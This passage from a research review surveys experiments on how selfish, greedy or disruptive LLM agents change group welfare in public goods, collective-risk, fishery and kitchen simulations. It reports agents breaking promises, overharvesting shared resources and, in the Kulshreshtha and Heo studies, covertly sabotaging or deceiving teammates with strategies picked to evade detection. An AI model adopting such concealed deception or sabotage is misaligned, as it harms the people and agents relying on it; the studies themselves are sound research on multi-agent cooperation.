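The collective-risk dilemma has no such line. With four players, a threshold of two contributors and a benefit of 2 for everyone, the totals are:

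| Contributors | Units kept | Benefits received | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.71 |

A group of four contributors does better if one or two of them turn selfish, because their contributions were unnecessary. If a third does too, efficiency drops from 1 to 0. Larger groups have the same sudden drop. In a group of 256 with a threshold of half, 128 contributors achieve the best possible total and 127 achieve the worst.

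In the common-pool resource game, today's harvest also affects tomorrow's stock. Let $s$ be the stock as a fraction of the most the resource can hold, and let $c$ be the share of members who harvest with restraint. After the harvest, $sc/2$ remains, and it regrows to

$$s_{\text{next}} = 3\left(\frac{sc}{2}\right) - 2\left(\frac{sc}{2}\right)^2$$

The stock stops changing when $s_{\text{next}} = s$. Dividing by $s$ and solving gives

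$$s^* = \frac{3c - 2}{c^2} = \frac{1}{c}\left(3 - \frac{2}{c}\right)$$

If all agents are restrained, the stock stays full. If nine in ten are restrained, it settles at 86% of capacity, and if three in four are, it settles at 44%. If two thirds or fewer are restrained, the stock dies out, because the group removes at least as much as regrows, even when the stock is small. Growth is logistic, as in Gupta and colleagues' fishery, so the stock regrows fastest from half of capacity, which is what a fully restrained group leaves after harvesting.

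A single greedy harvester profits in this game but greatly reduces what the others earn. In a 20-round game with four restrained players, each earns 40 units. If one of them always takes double, that player earns 46 and the other three earn 23 each, so the greedy player gains 6 units while the others lose 51 in total.

The next table compares the three games for four fixed players over 20 rounds. In the common-pool column, full restraint scores slightly below 1 because the best possible total requires everyone to empty the resource in the last round.

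| Selfish players out of four | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

The rules alone produce three very different welfare curves. With two selfish players, the group reaches its maximum welfare in one game and loses most of its welfare in another.

### Public goods groups of up to 256 agents

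Willis and colleagues ran the same comparison with the strategies their three models had written, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each composition, they played 200 games of 20 rounds and recorded the welfare efficiency of each game. Before each game, they drew the required numbers of Collective and Selfish strategies at random from a single model's sets, so changing a group's composition did not also change which model wrote its strategies.

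In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT strategies collapsed when the mix reached about 60% Selfish and 40% Collective, rather than changing linearly with the Selfish share. GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest welfare the game allows, with almost everyone defecting in every round.

Such a collapse requires strategies that react to one another. Claude's Collective strategies cooperated in 68% of the histories in the fingerprint test, and its Selfish ones in 8%. If they kept to these rates in every group, efficiency would fall in a straight line from 0.68 to 0.08 as the share of selfish agents rose.

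The reaction here is conditional cooperation, as shown by the two GPT strategies closest to the averages of the Collective and Selfish sets, one from each. The Collective strategy cooperates in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round.

The Selfish agent defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only if at least half of its opponents cooperated in each of the previous two rounds and the number cooperating did not fall in the latest round. If fewer than half cooperate two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game. In the second-to-last round, it cooperates only if every opponent cooperated in the previous two rounds.

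Put copies of these two strategies into a group of 16. The number of cooperators in each round then depends on whether the group starts with eight Collective members or seven:

| Round | 8 Collective, 8 Selfish | 7 Collective, 9 Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 to 19 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Welfare efficiency | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With eight Collective members, exactly half of the group cooperates in round 1, which is enough for all eight to continue. After seeing 8 of its 15 opponents cooperate in two rounds, each Selfish member cooperates from round 3 until the last round. With seven Collective members, round 1 is one cooperator short of half, so they stop. The Selfish members then see no reason to start, and nobody cooperates after round 1. Fixed players in the same two groups would score 0.50 and 0.44.

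Changing one member out of 16 greatly changes group welfare because the other members' responses amplify the effect. The same process happens more slowly among people, where conditional cooperators gradually contribute less in response to free-riders.

Real GPT groups contain many different strategies with different thresholds, so they won't necessarily collapse when exactly half the agents are selfish. Willis and colleagues report averages, which may also obscure how divided the outcomes are. Near the threshold, an average of 0.5 could come from some groups scoring above 0.9 and others close to 0, with hardly any near 0.5.

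Gemini groups kept a good level of welfare in this game even when every strategy was Selfish. Willis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first round, in which Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperate far more often than the other models' Selfish strategies do.

The code of a typical Gemini Selfish strategy suggests why early cooperation lasts. After cooperating, this strategy cooperates again as long as it earned at least 1 unit, which happens when at least half of the group contributed. If enough agents cooperate early, they can therefore sustain cooperation until the final round. The instruction to be selfish still allowed agents to cooperate when it benefited them, and Gemini's strategies did so more than the others.

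### The other two games and the effect of group size

In the collective-risk dilemma, groups of all three models did best when about half of their members were Collective. Groups with a larger Collective share contributed more units than the threshold required and wasted the excess. Fixed players showed the same pattern. To reach high welfare, Claude groups needed a Collective share of about 40%, GPT groups about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%.

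The fingerprint averages, which come from testing each persona separately, are a poor guide to how many cooperative agents a group needs. If each strategy contributed at its persona's average rate, half of the group would contribute once the Collective share reached 52% for Claude, 39% for GPT and 58% for Gemini. Claude and Gemini groups reached that point with fewer Collective members, and GPT groups needed more.

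Among groups with a Selfish majority, welfare deteriorated faster in the larger ones. Chance explains at least part of this, because the share of members who contribute stays closer to its average in a larger group. Suppose that each member contributes with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, and the threshold is half of the group. A group of four reaches the threshold 52% of the time, a group of 16 reaches it 28% of the time, and a group of 64 about 7%. A group of 256 reaches it less than once in a thousand rounds.

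Group size mattered most for Gemini in the common-pool game. Its groups of four did well whatever their mix of Selfish and Collective strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only 50% efficiency even when every strategy was Collective. That is about what a group of fixed players would score if three in ten always took double. All-Collective Claude and GPT groups did well at all four sizes, although their Selfish-majority groups also did worse as group size increased.

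It is unclear why Gemini's Collective strategies failed in large groups. The misleading adjective "collective" cannot fully explain the failure, because the word also affected Claude and GPT, whose all-Collective groups succeeded.

Gemini was the most robust model in one game and the least robust in another. A developer who tested it only in public goods groups, or only in groups of four, would have expected large groups to manage a shared resource well.

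### How much shortfall a group can absorb

The number of selfish members a group can tolerate also depends on how much the others give beyond what is needed. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the composition of groups in a different version of the collective-risk dilemma. They mixed different models and gave no agent a persona, so their results concern groups that differ in how their members tend to play.

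In the game Huynh and colleagues used, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with a probability given in the prompt. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The study tested five models in pairs. For each pair, it covered all five ways of mixing the two models in a group of six, with ten games per mixture at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%.

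Groups that mixed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B agents rarely reached the target. Gemini agents almost always contributed exactly 2 units in every round. Qwen agents did the same for nine rounds but usually contributed nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents collect exactly 120 units, so one missing contribution of 2 leaves the group short. Even groups with five Gemini agents and only one Qwen agent missed the target in 19 of 30 games.

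Claude Haiku 4.5 agents contributed slightly more, averaging 20.9 units each when they played among themselves. Six of them together contribute about 125 units, enough to cover one missing contribution, and groups of Claude agents did succeed with a single Qwen agent among them. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 92% of all failed mixed groups with Qwen would have succeeded if the Qwen agents had contributed 2 units instead of nothing in the last round, with all other moves unchanged.

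Contributing far more than the target requires can reduce a group's welfare by more than the extra protection is worth. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents contributed so much that they reached the target in every game. But averaged over all levels of risk, each agent's expected payoff was only 5.0 units, compared with 20.0 for Gemini agents, whose groups also always succeeded. Grok groups could tolerate many free-riders because their agents were already giving up most of their welfare through contributions.

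In this game, whether selfish agents raise or lower group welfare depends on the chance of catastrophe. If all six players contribute their fair share, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40 units times the chance that no catastrophe occurs. The table gives the average expected payoff when players who contribute nothing replace players who always contribute their fair share.

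| Free-riders out of six | Risk of 10% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 4.0 |

At a risk of 10%, the target is not worth the contributions needed to reach it, so every additional free-rider raises the group's welfare, but at 90%, even the first free-rider reduces it drastically. Researchers who report only how often groups reach the target would count both cases as failures.

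### A community with varying values

The games discussed so far give each agent two or three options and a known number of rounds. *Human Values Matter* uses a much less restricted setting and varies how many members of a community hold a particular Schwartz value. It also tests whether sharp changes appear outside games with a built-in threshold.

The community, called CIVA, has 25 residents in the main experiments, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, a resident observes its surroundings, exchanges messages and chooses what to do. It can work at one of three factories, look for information, do nothing or invest resources in creating a new resident. It can also give resources away, propose a merger of two factories or attack another resident. An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is richer than the victim. A successful attacker removes the victim and takes their resources.

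Each resident consumes about one unit of resources a day and starts with enough for roughly a week. The factories can together produce at most 25 units a day, only just enough to feed the initial population, and they reach full output only with many workers. Six workers bring a factory to half its capacity, and ten bring it to 77%. The workers share the output equally, so each additional worker raises the total but lowers each worker's share.

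The measure of success is the average population over the run divided by the initial population, which can exceed 1 if the community grows. It reflects survival rather than wealth, so a large, poor community can score higher than a small, rich one. For example, when every resident adopted benevolence, the population was more stable but output per resident fell slightly.

The researchers first gave all residents the same prompt, which told them either to embrace or to reject one of the ten values. Embracing benevolence or security stabilised the community, and rejecting either quickly led to collapse. Embracing power, tradition or stimulation (the pursuit of excitement and novelty) kept the population low. Rejecting tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled. Conformity made almost no difference.

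They then varied the prevalence of three values. Each resident received the value's prompt with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and residents without the prompt had no value instruction. They did three runs per level, each with an initial population of 15.

| Prompt | Effect on the population as prevalence rises |
|---|---|
| Embrace benevolence | Rises, and nearly doubles between 75% and 100% |
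| Reject benevolence | Falls |
| Embrace tradition | Falls |
| Reject tradition | Rises |
| Embrace power | Falls, and is close to zero at about 50% |
| Reject power | Changes irregularly, with large swings around 75% |

The prompt to reject benevolence is the closest to a selfish persona, because it tells the agent to focus on its own advantage and disregard others' well-being. The prompt to embrace power adds a desire for dominance, so it is closer to a competitive persona. With either prompt, the population fell as more residents received it, but not in proportion to the share who did.

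The location of the sharp changes is much less certain. One passage of the paper puts them at about 25% for rejecting benevolence and about 75% for embracing power. Another puts them near 50% for benevolence and tradition, and reports that the population under the power prompt was already close to zero at about 50%.

Three runs per level are too few to settle this. If the program assigned the prompt to each of 15 residents independently, the number who received it at a prevalence of 50% would typically vary by about two from run to run, or 13 percentage points, which is about half the gap between neighbouring levels. Five levels are also too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but gradual change.

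A population at 0% prevalence is not neutral either, because GPT-4o without a value prompt scored 5.5 for benevolence on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. The prompt to embrace benevolence raised the score to 5.9, and the prompt to reject it lowered the score to 1.2. A community in which half of the residents reject benevolence is therefore half selfish and half strongly benevolent. The population nearly doubled when the last quarter of the residents received the prompt to embrace benevolence, which is more surprising because the prompt changed their questionnaire answers so little.

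A separate analysis may explain abrupt changes. With a prevalence of 50%, the researchers started communities with 3 to 33 residents and estimated whether a population of a given size tends to grow or shrink. They found two sizes at which it does neither. A population below the smaller size tends to die out, and a population above it tends towards the larger size.

Without value prompts, the two sizes were 19.0 residents apart. When half of the residents rejected benevolence, the gap was only 5.4, so a community can look stable when it is a few deaths away from collapse. Rejecting power also reduced the gap, to 11.2, even though doing so sounds cooperative. Rejecting tradition widened it to 21.4.

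The researchers repeated the GPT-4o prevalence experiment with a Mistral model and found similar trends, including changes that were not proportional to prevalence, although the size of the effects differed. They also ran communities of 100 residents in which everyone either embraced or rejected benevolence. As in the smaller communities, those that embraced it grew and those that rejected it declined. They tested only these two extremes at this size, so they did not establish whether the sharp change comes at the same prevalence in a larger community.

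### Groups made up entirely of one type

Some researchers have tested only groups whose agents are all selfish or all cooperative. These experiments show how much group welfare changes when every agent's persona changes, but not what happens in mixed groups.

In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) had groups of three Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents trade three resources for ten rounds. The agents in a group were either all "proself", prompted to maximise their own benefit, or all "prosocial", prompted to seek mutual benefit. Each agent started with 5 units of each resource and received 15 units of its speciality every round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4 points and a set of all three 9 points. In each round, the agents negotiated and then simultaneously decided what to hand over, and they could break their promises.

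Under the scoring rule, an agent that never traded would finish with 195 points. If the three agents divided everything equally, each would finish with 55 complete sets, worth 495 points.

| Group | Average value | Standard deviation | Share of the possible gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proself | 300.3 | 108.8 | 35% |
| All prosocial | 343.0 | 84.1 | 49% |

Proself agents fell short of what they had promised more often than prosocial agents, who mostly delivered exactly what they had agreed. Some proself agents earned a great deal by delivering less than they promised. Wang and colleagues conclude that exchange guided by mutual benefit is more stable and efficient.

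The evidence for a difference in average value is weak. Five runs with three agents each give only 15 values for each orientation. The difference of 42.7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 36 even if one treats agents in the same group as independent. All agents also read in their decision prompt that strategic betrayal was one of their options and that betrayal becomes more common near the end. This may have made the prosocial groups less reliable than their persona alone would have.

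Still, entirely selfish groups did trade, and they captured about a third of the possible gain. Groups of unconditional defectors would have captured none. Each agent needed the others' resources every round, and an agent that cheated lost trading partners. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that broken promises of 10 to 15 units reduced later exchanges with the cheated partner by 97%. When members can refuse to trade with a particular cheat, self-interest supports some cooperation. In the anonymous games of Willis and colleagues, a player can only punish the whole group.

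The task can matter more than the personas. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave every member of a team the same level of agreeableness. The disagreeable prompt described the agent as very selfish, but also as unkind, uncooperative, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The teams wrote software, developed research ideas or bargained over a price. For software and research, a language model judged how many milestones a team had reached.

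| Model | Software milestones, no persona | Software milestones, disagreeable | Research milestones, no persona | Research milestones, disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

Disagreeable teams argued much more in both the software and research tasks. Their milestones fell by a statistically significant amount only for Grok in software, but for every model except Claude in research. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this difference arises because code has to satisfy formal rules however badly the team gets on, while a shared text has no such rules to protect it. In bargaining, disagreeable pairs almost never reached a deal. Agreement fell from 37% to 1% for GPT-4o and from 18% to 0% for DeepSeek, even though the agents kept exchanging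 offers at nearly the usual rate.

Selfishness was only one of the seven adjectives, so these results do not isolate its effect. When Keluskar and colleagues used more neutral wording, the harm was smaller, and how much remained depended on the model. The comparison still shows that a group can lose a lot of goodwill without losing much output. In a public goods game, cooperation is the output, so the same loss of goodwill would directly reduce welfare.

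### Whether there is a general tipping share

The selfish share at which groups fail varies by game and model. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT groups collapsed at a selfish share of about 60%, while Gemini groups did well even at 100%. In the common-pool game, even fixed players exhaust the resource once a third of them are greedy. In the collective-risk dilemma, having some selfish members improves the result. The community experiments suggest sharp changes somewhere between 25% and 75%, but don't show exactly where.

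The game and the model both matter because a collapse happens when cooperation falls below a critical level. The rules may set that level, as in the collective-risk dilemma, or the members' strategies may, as with the GPT strategies that require half of the group to cooperate. The number of selfish agents needed to cause a collapse depends on how often agents with selfish prompts cooperate anyway and how much the others contribute beyond the minimum. Group size determines how much chance affects the outcome.

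Experiments on conventions among language-model agents suggest something similar. In these experiments, a committed minority tries to replace a convention that the whole population has settled on. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the size of the minority needed varies with the model, the population size, the two competing conventions and which of them is already established.

A share of cooperative agents large enough to sustain cooperation can be too small to restore it after a collapse. In the example with 16 GPT strategies, eight Collective members are enough to start and maintain cooperation. But if the group starts with seven and collapses, replacing a Selfish member with an eighth Collective one later in the game does not restore cooperation. The newcomer cooperates in its first round, then stops because almost no one else cooperated.

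## What a single selfish or cooperative member can do

One member's effect on the group depends on how much it can change the outcome and whether the others can offset the change. In the one-unit public goods game of Willis and colleagues, nobody can give extra to replace a free-rider's unit, but one free-rider in a group of 256 fixed players deprives the group of only 1/256 of the achievable gain. In a threshold game, one missing unit can make the group lose everything, but another member may be able to supply it. When members share a stock, one member taking too much also shrinks later harvests, and the others can offset this only by taking less.

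### One greedy fisher

The lake in GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues, holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses for good. Five fishers who take 10 tons each leave 50, which double to 100, so they can take the same amount every month and have 120 tons each after twelve months.

Suppose one of them takes 20 tons a month and nobody adjusts. In the first month, the group catches 60 tons and leaves 40, which double to 80. In the second month, it catches 60 again and leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month, the five fishers try to catch 60 tons and empty the lake. The greedy fisher ends with at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught in a year of restraint.

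If the other four cut their catches to 7.5 tons each, the group takes 50 tons and the lake survives. (Agents must choose whole tons, so in practice they would alternate between 7 and 8.) Over the year, the greedy fisher gets 240 tons, twice what it would get under equal shares, and each of the others gets 90. The group's total is the same as under equal shares, so the greedy fisher's gain comes entirely from the others. Cutting their catches is still their best response, even though it rewards greed, because they would get only about 25 tons each if they let the lake collapse.

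The others learn about the large catch only after the first month, when the lake is on its way to 80 tons. If the greedy fisher continues to take 20 tons, the other four have to limit themselves to 2.5 tons each for a month to refill the lake, and then to 7.5 tons each to keep it full. Even if the greedy fisher cuts back to 10 tons, the others can't go back to taking 10 tons each right away, because that is sustainable only when the lake is full. If all five take 10 tons from the second month on, the stock falls from 80 to 60 to 20 tons, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

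GovSim lets an agent request the whole lake, so one fisher can destroy the resource in a month. If it catches more than 50 tons, the others cannot offset the catch even if they stop fishing. A single restrained fisher has much less power because it can give up only its own share of 10 tons, which offsets an excess of 2.5 tons by each of the other four. If those four take 20 tons each, the stock falls to 40 tons by the next month even if the fifth catches nothing.

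### Stronger and weaker models on the same lake

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, had different models fish this lake. A group of five DeepSeek-V3 agents fished almost perfectly for twelve months, while a group of five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers then mixed the two models and ran each mixture three times. The table's second column shows what the lake would hold after a month if each GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons and each DeepSeek agent took 10. The other columns are averages from the experiment.

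| GPT-4o-mini agents out of five | Expected stock after a month | Months survived | Total catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 1 | 80 | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 60 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Four DeepSeek agents could cope with one GPT-4o-mini agent, but a single DeepSeek agent could not help a group with four GPT-4o-mini agents. This is partly because the agents can talk only after the first harvest, when four heavy harvesters have already left almost nothing to negotiate over.

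Discussion helped when enough fish remained. In one run, the only GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month, while the DeepSeek agents caught 10 each. The DeepSeek agents asked about the large catch, explained how the lake regrows and proposed a limit of 10 tons. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed and kept to the limit the following month, when one DeepSeek agent took only 6 tons. The group still caught 46 tons from a lake of 80, which can sustain only 40, so it must have cut back again later to survive the year. In the groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents, both also reduced their catches after the discussion, but two of the three runs collapsed, one after three months and the other after four.

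Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can pull weaker ones towards sustainable fishing, but their results with another strong model, GPT-4-turbo, show that this may not prevent collapse. Groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents achieved a perfect score. When a GPT-4o-mini agent replaced one of the five, every group collapsed, after 3.7 months on average. More than two thirds of the catches in these mixed groups exceeded the sustainable level. The GPT-4o-mini agent made only a fifth of the catches, so the GPT-4-turbo agents must have overfished too. They may have kept taking about 10 tons each from a lake that was no longer full, which would empty it by the fourth month.

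Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of a single deviant by giving one agent a selfish persona rather than using a weaker model. Four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Compared with ordinary groups of five, average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer harvested heavily at first and then adjusted after discussions with the others. The newcomer also knew nothing of the group's history, so some of the damage could have come from ignorance of what the group had agreed. A comparison with a neutral newcomer would have separated the effect of selfishness from that of ignorance.

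### A river to clean and an orchard to spare

On the lake, a cooperative member can help only by holding back. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of task with one in which a cooperative member can do extra work. It places five agents in two small grid worlds. In one, apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and cleaning it takes time and tools whose effects the agents have to discover. In the other, the agents pick apples in an orchard, where a picked apple grows back quickly if several others still hang nearby, rarely if only one does, and never if none do.

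In both worlds, the prompt told every agent that only the apples it ate itself would count. The agents could not talk, but they could see what nearby agents did and keep notes from one trial to the next. Each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps. In the mixed teams, each agent ran on a different model: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. These teams played three episodes in each world.

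The Claude agent did a growing share of the river cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any team of five identical models except the all-Claude team. Because it did so much of the cleaning, Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

Guo and colleagues overstate what Claude did alone when they conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good. After the third trial of one episode, the Claude agent noted that three of the other four agents were also treating waste and that the fourth never cleaned. The researchers also did not run the same team without Claude, so it is unclear how dirty the river would have become.

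In the orchard game, teams of five Claude agents averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.6 to 10.2 for teams of the other four models, but Claude lost this advantage in the mixed team. It earned no more than its companions, and the orchard was bare as early as in the other models' own teams. The Claude agents noted that rivals stripped the patches within about 65 steps and that apples they left hanging mostly went to others. One Claude agent used the game's only way to punish another agent, a beam that sends its target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. It hit the heaviest harvester, but this did not stop that agent. Claude still waited for each apple's most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving apples to regrow.

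When one agent cleans the river, its work can make up for cleaning that others leave undone. Free-riders eat some of the resulting apples, but that doesn't make the river dirty again. In the orchard, however, others can undo one agent's restraint. An apple left on the tree helps the orchard only while it hangs there, and anyone can take it.

This advantage of public goods depends on members being able to do more than their share. An agent at the river can clean as much as time allows, but a contributor in the one-unit game can't give more than its one unit.

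Guo and colleagues also gave different personas to five agents running on the same model, GPT-6 Luna. Some were told to put the group's total above their own score, and the others were told to care only about their own. The researchers tested every number of cooperators from zero to five. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones, however many of their companions were cooperative. At the river, a single cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because without any cleaning there were few apples to eat. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to clean the river if nobody else will, but no such reason to spare the orchard.

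One member can do the work for the rest of the group even when the agents don't differ in model or persona. In one river team of five GPT-6 Luna agents without role instructions, an agent ate 39 apples in a trial without going near the water. Another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing.

### One missing payment

In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk dilemma, a fair share for each of the six players is 20 of their 40 units, so one player could fully cover for another who gives nothing. Whether a player does this depends on what the players do by default and on when the shortfall appears.

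The composition experiments showed that agents based on Qwen3-235B typically contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The table gives the share of games in which groups reached the target with one Qwen agent, and with five Qwen agents and one agent of another model. Each group of six identical agents played 60 games, and each mixture played 30.

| Other model | Six of this model | Five of this model, one Qwen | One of this model, five Qwen |
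|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Groups with five Gemini agents usually had no surplus to cover the Qwen agent's missing payment. Another player could have closed the gap by paying 4 in the last round, but all six players chose at the same time, so nobody could react to the missing payment. A group can protect itself against a last-round defector only by building a surplus in advance, as the Claude and Grok groups did.

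When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent reduced the expected payoff of the other five from 20.0 to 9.2 units each. The Qwen agent's expected payoff was only slightly higher, at 9.5. It saved 2 units but lost far more by making the group fail.

A single generous member could have the opposite effect. At the same risk, Qwen agents in a group of their own had an expected payoff of 2.2 units each. With one Grok agent in the group, the five Qwen agents had an expected payoff of 13.5 units each, and the Grok agent had 8.8.

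Grok was not responding to the group's need, however. Huynh and colleagues showed this by placing one agent with five scripted partners who always gave the same amount. The agent saw all its partners' past contributions but did not know they followed a script. The next table shows how many units the agent gave over the ten rounds, averaged over 50 games.

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
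|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

An agent gains nothing by contributing in the first or last column, because five partners who give nothing put the target out of reach and five who give 4 units reach it without help. Grok gave about the same in all three cases. Its total depended mostly on its first move, and after opening with 4 units it usually gave 4 in every later round. Qwen gave most when its partners gave nothing, which looks like an attempt to compensate, though it could not succeed. It contributed 12 of its 30 units after the target had become impossible to reach. Claude, Gemini and GPT agents almost always stopped at that point, so they took account of what their partners had done.

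None of the models made much use of the stated risk. With partners who always give 2 units, an agent earns most by giving nothing if the risk is below 50% and a total of 20 units if it is above, but no model changed its total by more than 2 units between low and high risk. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%. Four of the five models also contributed in groups made up only of copies of themselves when the risk was zero and contributing could benefit nobody. Several could identify the better strategy when asked in a separate call, but their play hardly changed. A Gemini or Claude group may reach the target because it happens to match what its members would give anyway, so its success is weak evidence that they would work out how to cover for a defector.

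### Noticing a bad member and covering for it

The others must also recognise the problem before they can compensate for it. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) made this difficult for groups of four GovSim agents. Before each simulation, its system drafted several plans for one uncooperative agent, based on a strategy such as greed, deception or threats. It chose one partly for how hard it would be to detect and how well its messages might persuade the others, then revised it after every round.

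GPT-4.1-mini groups preserved the resource for all twelve rounds when they had no uncooperative member. Groups with one uncooperative member lasted 5.2 rounds on average across the strategies, and none reached the end. GPT-5-mini groups with one lasted 6.0 rounds on average, and a fifth reached the end. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups with an uncooperative member, 34% of harvests exceeded the sustainable level. That member made only a quarter of the harvests, so some of the others also took too much. They may have imitated it, or they may have kept taking the same amount while the stock shrank.

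Groups with a deceptive member lasted longer than groups with a greedy member. Greedy agents could also use polite language to conceal their greed, so concealment alone doesn't explain the difference. The greedy agents may have taken more early on.

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, looked more closely at how a team reacts to a disruptive member. Four GPT-5.4 mini agents made soup together in a version of the video game Overcooked and sent messages while they worked. In most of the 720 episodes, one agent had a hidden persona that made it disrupt the team in about 30% of its actions. One persona promised to do one task and did another, one took over its teammates' tasks, and one left ingredients on inconvenient tables, which slowed later steps.

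The teams named the culprit in 88% to 97% of episodes, depending on the persona. They named it and described the problem in the same message in only 61% of episodes with the promise-breaker, 54% with the agent that took over tasks and 31% with the one that misplaced ingredients. This last persona also reduced soup production the most, and the teams noticed it roughly 30 actions later than they noticed the other two.

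Teams recovered some of their output after detecting the promise-breaker, but they did not clearly recover from the misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to messages that combine blame with a diagnosis. But the experiment did not vary the messages independently, and problems that are easier to see may be easier both to describe and to repair.

The teammates often compensated by doing the work themselves. In groups with the promise-breaker, 48% of corrective messages announced a change in the speaker's own plans instead of telling the promise-breaker what to do. This made sense, because the software prevented messages from changing the promise-breaker's actions.

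When the prompt told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown, teams coped better with the most damaging persona, but teams without any bad member produced 37.5% less soup. A developer who expects few bad members could therefore lose more output by using this prompt than from the occasional disruption.

According to 2006 organisational research by Felps and colleagues, which Heo and colleagues cite, one "bad apple" can spread dysfunction through a group of people. The outcome depends strongly on whether members trace the trouble to a particular person. The kitchen teams also benefited when they could connect a problem to its source. The parallel is limited, though, because the research on people concerns the spread of bad behaviour, while the kitchen experiment mainly measured how the others repaired the damage. The conditional cooperators in public goods experiments are a closer match,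 because they contribute less after seeing others free-ride.

Covering for a teammate is also easier in a kitchen than in a social dilemma. All four agents in the kitchen want the same soup, so an agent that takes over a neglected task also benefits. But a fisher who cuts back to make room for a greedy neighbour gives up some of its own income.

### From different models to different personas

These experiments create a deviant member in two ways: some combine different models, and others give one agent a different persona.

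| Experiment | What differs between members | Social dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Curvo and colleagues | Model | Yes |
| Huynh and colleagues | Model | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, five-model teams | Model | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, role instructions | Persona | Yes |
| Piatti and colleagues, selfish newcomer | Persona and knowledge of the past | Yes |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Persona, revised each round | Yes |
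| Heo and colleagues | Persona | No |

A catch of 20 tons reduces the lake's fish stock by the same amount whether the fisher is selfish or has miscalculated. The other members see the catch but not the fisher's prompt, so their first reaction should be similar in both cases, unless the fisher's messages influence them.

The deviant's own response is much less likely to carry over to an agent with a selfish persona. GPT-4o-mini seems to have overfished because it failed to think ahead. When Curvo and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about what would happen if everyone took too much, five GPT-4o-mini agents sustained the lake perfectly for twelve months. An explanation from a teammate can correct such an error. A selfish agent, however, may understand the consequences of overfishing and still take 20 tons because it expects the others to cut back.

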